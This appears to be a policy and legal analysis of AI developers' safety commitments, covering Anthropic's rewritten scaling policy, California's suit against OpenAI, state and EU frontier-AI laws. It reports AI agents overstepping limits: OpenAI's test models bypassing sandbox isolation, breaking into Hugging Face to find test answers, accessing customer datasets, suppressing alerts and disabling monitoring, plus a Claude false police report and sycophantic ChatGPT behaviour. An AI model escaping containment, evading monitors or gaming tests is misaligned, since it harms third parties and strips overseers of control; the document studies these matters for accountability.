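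The rule was looser than many people remember. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, points out that the 2023 text said only that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. The company also reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers didn't match them. Even so, one longtime critic recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them "to a mast", as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

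Version 3.0 removed the general rule on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes regular risk reports. It also publishes goals for its safety work, but says these are "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay AI development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

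One is that Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In that second case, Anthropic would delay until it was at least as careful as they were.

Neither situation is likely to arise often. Dario Amodei has written that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. Strong evidence about every rival's safety would be even harder to get. The most likely emergency is a close race with at least one careless competitor, and in that case Anthropic's policy commits it only to "strongly consider" pausing.

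Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

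*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI largely accepted this, noting that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protections and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But GovAI also warned that other developers had copied Anthropic's framework and might now abandon their commitments. The essay replies that Anthropic's defence could be true and still prove the critics' point, because a company's promise to stop was never worth much if it can't afford to stop alone. Stopping also becomes harder to afford as investors pay more for the company's growth.

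The critics are right that the old rule was valuable mainly in the situation where Anthropic now declines to follow it. A company gives up little by promising to be careful when everyone else is careful. But Anthropic's argument has some merit, because stopping alone could leave the world no safer. That depends on how far ahead the company is and whether its example would influence others, and the policy contains no estimate of either.

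The timing is also somewhat suspicious. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had reached the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Crossing that threshold would mainly have required a written case about the risk of misaligned models, and Anthropic had already volunteered to write such reports. Anthropic therefore wasn't avoiding an immediate pause when it dropped the stopping rule, but its models were approaching levels at which the rule might have mattered.

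Some of Anthropic's earlier amendments also came at convenient moments. In October 2024 the company disclosed four ways it had fallen short in the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that a security standard had to protect against, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

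These lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them itself, which is more than most developers have done. A company that admits to being three days late probably takes its rules fairly seriously. But the public knows about the lapses only because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish what it found.

### Google's list of forbidden uses

In 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, Google adopted AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything that contravenes international law and human rights. Google removed the whole list in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight, testing and benefits that outweigh foreseeable risks.

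Any employee could have pointed to the line in Google's 2018 principles that forbade building a targeting system for a missile. Under the new principles, Google could build one and argue that a human would supervise it and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the revision partly by citing global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead. Anthropic gave a similar reason a year later. Each company gave up a rule that others could see it break and adopted one that depends much more on its own judgment.

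### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after giving up its stopping rule, Anthropic still postponed pretraining its next model, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

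Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when US rivals are so close. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved. These are real sacrifices, since the same people could have been improving the product.

Investors did not seem to mind, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence against the theory that the stock market will punish restraint. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have raised the price. Investors may also react differently to a six-month delay.

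Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outside evaluators may also be able to check, since Anthropic has begun giving them access similar to its employees'.

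The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The estimate is far shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project expects the wait to matter more if it continues throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

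The training delay may still have been useful even if these estimates are right. Anthropic said it wanted to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work by skilled people might achieve that even if the delay barely changed when dangerous AI arrived. But the delay gives the rest of the world little extra time to prepare. It is good evidence that Anthropic will make a moderate sacrifice for safety, though we can infer little from it about what the company would do if the sacrifice were ten times larger.

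No published threshold required the delay. Amodei said the company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard than it then met. Anthropic was therefore more careful than its policy required, but nobody could have demanded the delay if the company had decided otherwise.

### Whether a rule its author can rewrite is a commitment

A company that can rewrite a rule is still committed to it to some extent, because staff may resign over the change, journalists will compare the versions, and directors have to put their names to it. Suppose a company considers these consequences as bad as losing $200 million. It would keep a rule that required a delay costing $50 million, but rewrite one that required a delay costing $2 billion. Such a rule can prevent carelessness and small compromises, but it is likely to fail when a great deal of money is at stake, which is when a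 mission most needs protection.

This fits the record reasonably well. Developers have run the tests, published the reports and accepted some delays, but they have also weakened several rules that could have forced them to give up much more. Because rivals also changed during these years, the record can't show how much of the weakening was meant to avoid those sacrifices and how much reflected an honest change of mind.

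Companies clearly should revise some of their safety rules, as OpenAI's early worry about GPT-2 showed. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain early abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. The company later concluded that those abilities did not justify the safeguards, and replaced the automatic trigger with further testing. It is difficult to allow corrections like this without also letting a company escape a rule when it becomes expensive to follow.

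Delaying changes that weaken a policy would help to separate corrections from attempts to escape a rule. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it could legitimately remove a rule on the day the rule would have stopped a release. If weakening changes took effect only after 90 days, the company could still correct its mistakes, but it would have to follow the old rule in any crisis it had not foreseen 90 days earlier. Requiring an outsider's consent, as in OpenAI's agreement with California, would constrain a company more. Laws that require developers to follow their published frameworks discourage them from ignoring a rule, but also give them more reason to change it first.

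## Safety claims as deceptive statements

Deception law applies to what a developer told the public while its old safety rules were in force, even if it has since rewritten them. It penalizes a company for creating a false impression, though it doesn't make the company keep its promises. A statement that nobody could enforce as a promise can therefore still lead to a lawsuit.

Suppose a developer writes on its website that it monitors every test of its models. A reader has no contract with the company and can't legally require the monitoring. But if the developer monitors only half of its tests, a state attorney general can sue because the false claim is likely to mislead customers.

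Promises are harder to challenge as deceptive, because they can't be false in the ordinary sense when the company makes them. Courts therefore treat a promise as a statement about what the speaker intends. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on controlling advanced AI would be deceptive if the company's leaders never meant to keep it, but not merely because OpenAI failed to do so. The best evidence of the leaders' intent would be internal messages, which plaintiffs usually see only after a judge has let the case go forward.

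### What a plaintiff has to prove

Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has treated a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Most states have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a practice can be "fraudulent" if it is merely likely to deceive the public.

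Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, have to prove more than those who sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in the registration statement for a share offering.

| | Consumer deception in California | Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | False registration statement (section 11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Investors who traded the shares | Investors whose shares came from the offering |
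| What was wrong with the statement | Likely to deceive a reasonable member of the public | False or misleading about something a reasonable investor would consider important | Same as for securities fraud |
| Company's state of mind | Irrelevant | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant |
| Reliance on the statement | Attorney general need not show it | Required, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares | Usually not required |
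| Loss | Attorney general need not show it | A loss caused by the deception | A fall below the offer price |

A statement can be literally true and still break any of these rules. For example, a developer tells a half-truth if it boasts of passing nine safety tests but doesn't mention that it failed a tenth.

### Where courts draw the line on puffery

Companies usually defend a challenged safety claim as puffery, meaning it was too vague to rely on. Judges look at how specific the claim is, whether any fact could prove it wrong, and what the company said around it.

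Hewlett-Packard won on this defence in 2017. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the company's code of conduct. Investors sued, arguing that by publishing and promoting the code, Hewlett-Packard had implied that its leaders followed it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a code of ethics expresses what a company wants its people to do and doesn't guarantee that they do it. Otherwise, it said, almost any misconduct at a company with a code would become securities fraud.

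In 2015, taxi companies sued Uber in California over advertising that promised the safest ride on the road. Uber argued that the promise was puffery. The judge let much of the case continue because Uber had also described its background checks in detail and compared them with those for taxi drivers, which could lead a reasonable customer to conclude that an Uber ride was measurably safer. The ruling did not decide whether the advertising was false.

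A mission statement is much more like Hewlett-Packard's code than Uber's claims about its background checks. The table below applies the same reasoning to four sentences a developer might publish.

| Sentence | Probable treatment | What would prove it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We build safe AI." | Puffery by itself, but riskier in an advertisement aimed at parents | Unclear, because nobody has agreed how safe is safe enough |
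| "We believe our safeguards are adequate." | An opinion, which can mislead if the company doubts it or hides facts that undercut it | Internal warnings that the safeguards were failing |
| "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." | A factual claim | One model released without the tests |
| "Our test environments are monitored at all times." | A factual claim with no room for exceptions | Records of an hour when nobody and nothing was watching |

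The treatment of opinions comes from a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company, in which the Supreme Court ruled that investors can reasonably expect an opinion in a registration statement to have some basis. A developer that called its safeguards adequate after its own safety staff had told it they were not would therefore risk liability, even if its chief executive sincerely disagreed with the staff.

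The two factual claims also leave some room for evasion. A developer could "test" a model for ten minutes, or record everything that happens in a test environment and never read the records. Both claims would still be literally true, so a plaintiff would have to argue that a reasonable reader expects more. Anthropic's statement that "We aim to build" interpretable systems is legally safer than any of the four, because it would be false only if the company were not trying to build them.

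### The Hugging Face incident

California's suit against OpenAI is about factual claims like these. It arose from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models, which were being tested on their hacking ability. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and that Hugging Face concluded the models were looking for the answers to the test.

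OpenAI doesn't dispute the core of this. The company itself announced the incident on 21 July, and in a report on 26 August it acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

OpenAI also said that the incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face, however, found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that Hugging Face's customer data was unaffected too.

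### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September.

In the complaint's deception claim, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly, and also told them that it tested the models in sandboxes, isolated environments strong enough to keep them from causing harm outside. Bonta calls these assurances misleading because, he alleges, the environment was flawed and OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

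Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies one as the Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous and robust monitoring. OpenAI wrote the framework voluntarily and can amend it alone, so Bonta probably couldn't have sued just to enforce it. But he can use it as evidence of what OpenAI led people to believe, and compare that with what the company did.

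According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap alone doesn't prove deception. The two counts may use different definitions, and keeping an incident private is misleading only if OpenAI had suggested that its public list was complete or had made another statement that the undisclosed incidents contradict.

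Bonta is challenging specific assurances about monitoring and containment. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention OpenAI's mission, although his 2025 agreement with the company deals with it directly. Focusing on the assurances is sensible because OpenAI would call the mission puffery, whereas its own records could show whether anyone was watching a test environment.

Bonta may find those records hard to get. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He pleads the whole case "based on information and belief", the standard legal phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove first-hand. No court has ruled on any of his allegations.

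OpenAI has some plausible defences to the deception claim. Its staff noticed suspicious activity in late June and connected it to the tests, which suggests that OpenAI had some monitoring but that people responded badly to the findings. Whether the claim of "robust monitoring" was still false depends on exactly what OpenAI said and when. OpenAI could also argue that its assurances weren't material, since few people chose ChatGPT because of how the company isolates unreleased models. That argument is weaker where a business or hospital gave OpenAI's agents access to its computers.

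### Public nuisance and the remedies

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that those people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves.

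A California appeals court already stretched nuisance law a long way in 2017, when it upheld a judgment against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But lead paint was in a huge number of homes, and OpenAI will presumably reply that an attack on one company, however serious, interfered with that company's rights and not the public's. The other alleged incidents therefore matter a lot to this claim, particularly those that affected public websites and a foreign government's health database.

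Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations.

- If each of 80 incidents is one violation by both defendants, the total is 80 × 2 × $2,500 = **$400,000**.
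- If each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance counts as one, the total is 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = **$5 billion**.

California's courts used the second method in a case about pelvic mesh implants, counting Johnson & Johnson's individual marketing materials and other communications as violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. Judges can set the penalty below the maximum, though, and the court in that case used $1,250 per violation.

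An injunction could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor its test environments continuously, a voluntary practice would become a legal duty that OpenAI couldn't change on its own, and it would face further penalties for each breach.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

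Pusateri's first point has some support. Four days earlier, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes incidents involving Anthropic's Claude, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. But even if other labs have the same problem, OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring could still be inaccurate. Pusateri's point is a better answer to the nuisance claim, because the court will have to decide what a reasonable developer would do.

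The nonprofits rely on the same California statute to make a much broader claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that developing AGI or superintelligence is itself an unlawful business practice, and they want a judge to freeze work on the most advanced models. While Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to do what it said it would, the nonprofits object to the companies carrying out their stated missions. Their case is far harder than Bonta's because no statute plainly forbids building AGI.

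### Other states and federal agencies

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. They coordinated, but each filed a separate case in a state court. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced users' delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others.

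Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about the product's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, a surprising request in a consumer protection case.

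These suits come closer than California's to testing the word "safe". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as complaining that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous advice. "Safe" is probably easier to enforce here than in a mission statement, because a parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old will reasonably expect it not to coach the child in self-harm. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, and listed protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

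Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. Its ten counts include four for deceptive and unfair practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The others are for negligence, product liability and public nuisance, so Florida can still win over ChatGPT's effects even if it fails to prove that OpenAI's statements were deceptive. Such cases can be expensive. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

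Federal agencies have applied the same principles to much smaller companies. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but it was 53% accurate in a test on general writing. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a combined $400,000 in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI. All of these companies settled, so no court ruled on the claims. Their claims were also measurable, unlike claims about "beneficial AGI".

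### What the stock market listing adds for Anthropic

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it became liable under section 11 for any materially false statement in its registration statement, even if everyone involved believed the statement was true. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to check the company's claims before publication.

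Suppose the registration statement had described a safety test that Anthropic never ran. If the truth emerged and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60, an investor who had bought in the offering could claim up to $23 a share. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes. If the shares stayed above $83, the investor would recover nothing under section 11, however serious the lie. The investor could still sue under Rule 10b-5, which also covers what the company says after listing, but would have to prove intent or recklessness.

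Federal law protects many predictions by listed companies if they come with adequate warnings, but the protection doesn't extend to initial public offerings. The warnings can also be misleading. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting a privacy risk as hypothetical after it had found a flaw. An AI developer that warned of a possible loss of control, without mentioning that one had already happened, could face the same argument.

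A court would very probably treat Anthropic's mission as an aspiration, so these rules do little to enforce it. Section 11 is more useful for concrete descriptions, such as how the company tests its models or what the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do. But it protects only investors. If a model badly hurt thousands of people and the share price didn't fall, shareholders would have no claim, and the people hurt would have to sue under other laws.

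### Why vague promises are safer to make

Deception law penalizes companies whose conduct doesn't match their claims. A company can comply by behaving better, but making fewer claims is often cheaper.

Suppose one developer writes that it monitors its test environments at all times, but does so 99% of the time. Another writes that it "takes monitoring seriously" and monitors its tests 60% of the time. The first developer is much more careful, but its statement is false. The second's statement is probably too vague for a court to examine, so a lawyer would advise the first developer to copy that wording.

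Staying silent can carry even less legal risk. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a company doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements merely by staying silent, unless the omission makes something it did say misleading. Disclosure can also help a company's opponents, as other developers have probably noticed. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

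Other pressures push developers to make specific claims. A bank that wants to give an AI agent access to its accounts will ask how the developer monitors it, and won't be satisfied with "we take monitoring seriously". Developers also need specific evidence to persuade regulators and skilled recruits. A judge could reasonably be lenient with a developer that stated its limits honestly, for example by writing that it monitors its tests continuously except during outages, which it lists each quarter. That statement is more informative and harder to challenge than a claim to monitor them "at all times".

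But these pressures are weakest for the claims that matter most to people who aren't customers, such as how a developer contains a model it hasn't released. Only a law can stop a developer from staying silent about such claims. The law can require the developer to publish specific safety rules and, as California now does, ban false statements about the risks of frontier models.

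## Laws that hold developers to their published safety rules

A court can't find a developer's account of its safety rules deceptive if the developer has published nothing about them. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have tried to close this gap by requiring developers to write and publish their own safety rules, and by penalizing those that break the rules or give a false account of how they follow them. Each developer chooses its own tests, so legislators don't need to know which ones will suit next year's models, but public officials can hold the developer to its choice.

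### Who California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

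A developer's revenue is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence intends to have only one product, a superintelligence, so it could train a model far above the threshold before it earned anything. It would then have to report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework, and the law sets penalties only for large developers. The legislature noted in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day require further legislation.

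### The duty to publish a framework and follow it

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The developer must explain which capabilities it treats as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, what protections it applies, and how it reviews the tests and protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also cover industry standards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risk from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight.

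The law requires developers to describe their approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard. A developer that wrote "we use outside assessors when we consider it appropriate" would arguably have covered the topic of outside assessors, and it would be almost impossible to show that the developer had broken its own rule.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. It covers only the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A framework therefore doesn't have to address a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm.

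Large developers must review their frameworks every year. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could arguably relax a rule, release a model the next day and give its reasons three weeks later. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its general stopping rule in February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking the policy therefore does not automatically break the law. The state's attorney general could still argue that the policy also fits the law's definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

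Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarize in it their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years.

### False statements and honest mistakes

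SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misstating how they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's older, more general Unfair Competition Law is stricter in this respect, because it has no such exception when the attorney general sues.

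The good-faith exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a bioweapons test on every model, and a contractor secretly skips the test for one model. If the chief executive then honestly says that the company tested every model, the exception would probably protect that statement, but the company would still have broken its framework.

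### Incident reports and the Hugging Face break-in

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The first major incident after California's AI safety law took effect apparently didn't have to be reported. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack only if it does catastrophic harm.

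The SB 53 provision that best fits the behaviour of OpenAI's models covers models that use "deceptive techniques" against their developer to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. OpenAI's models did bypass controls, but breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unplanned attack by hundreds of AI agents arguably does demonstrate this. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, and signing this narrower one.

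The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and a developer with worse monitoring might never have found out. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one expert's view that such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford compliance. That may be true, but the monitoring requirement would still fix a weakness in the law.

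Even incidents that qualify for reporting remain mostly hidden from the public. California's public records law exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send the state, normally every three months. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature and governor each year, but only with anonymized, combined information.

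### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its framework. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Contracts can't prevent such reports. To be protected, the employee must report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, not to a journalist.

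If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. SB 53 allows them to withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but doesn't require them to.

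But the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and notices that someone has switched off the monitoring might not qualify.

SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government, so calling whistleblower protection an "illusion" is too strong. An engineer would be least protected when reporting something dangerous that breaks no law, which could easily happen because SB 53 lets developers write most of the rules.

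### How large the fines are

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Anthropic reported $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of that revenue, and fines for 90 violations would total at most $90 million, or about half a day's revenue.

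Suppose a developer could earn an extra $10 million a day by releasing a model a week before finishing the tests in its framework. It would gain $70 million and risk a $1 million fine. The fine alone wouldn't deter it, but a lawsuit could also expose internal messages, worry customers and help shareholders sue. The penalty probably works best against breaches that save little money, such as publishing a report late.

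### New York and Illinois

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it banned large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, dropped both provisions and copied much of SB 53. The amendments also removed a section protecting AI whistleblowers and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

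The amended act is still stricter than California's in some ways. The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. It also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording gives its attorney general a somewhat better argument against a framework that contains almost nothing.

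New York's act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers, that can write further rules and add reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts to build, release or operate a frontier model in the state. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and independent audit requirements begin a year later. Its maximum fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

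### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic would earn about $50 billion in 2026 if its fourth-quarter revenue matched its third-quarter revenue, and a fine in 2027 could then reach about $1.5 billion.

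The Act's wording is general, so independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter requires a framework, as California does, but it prescribes much more of the content. Developers must always consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, allow a safety margin, and hold back a model if they can't show that its risks are acceptable. They also need independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

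| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
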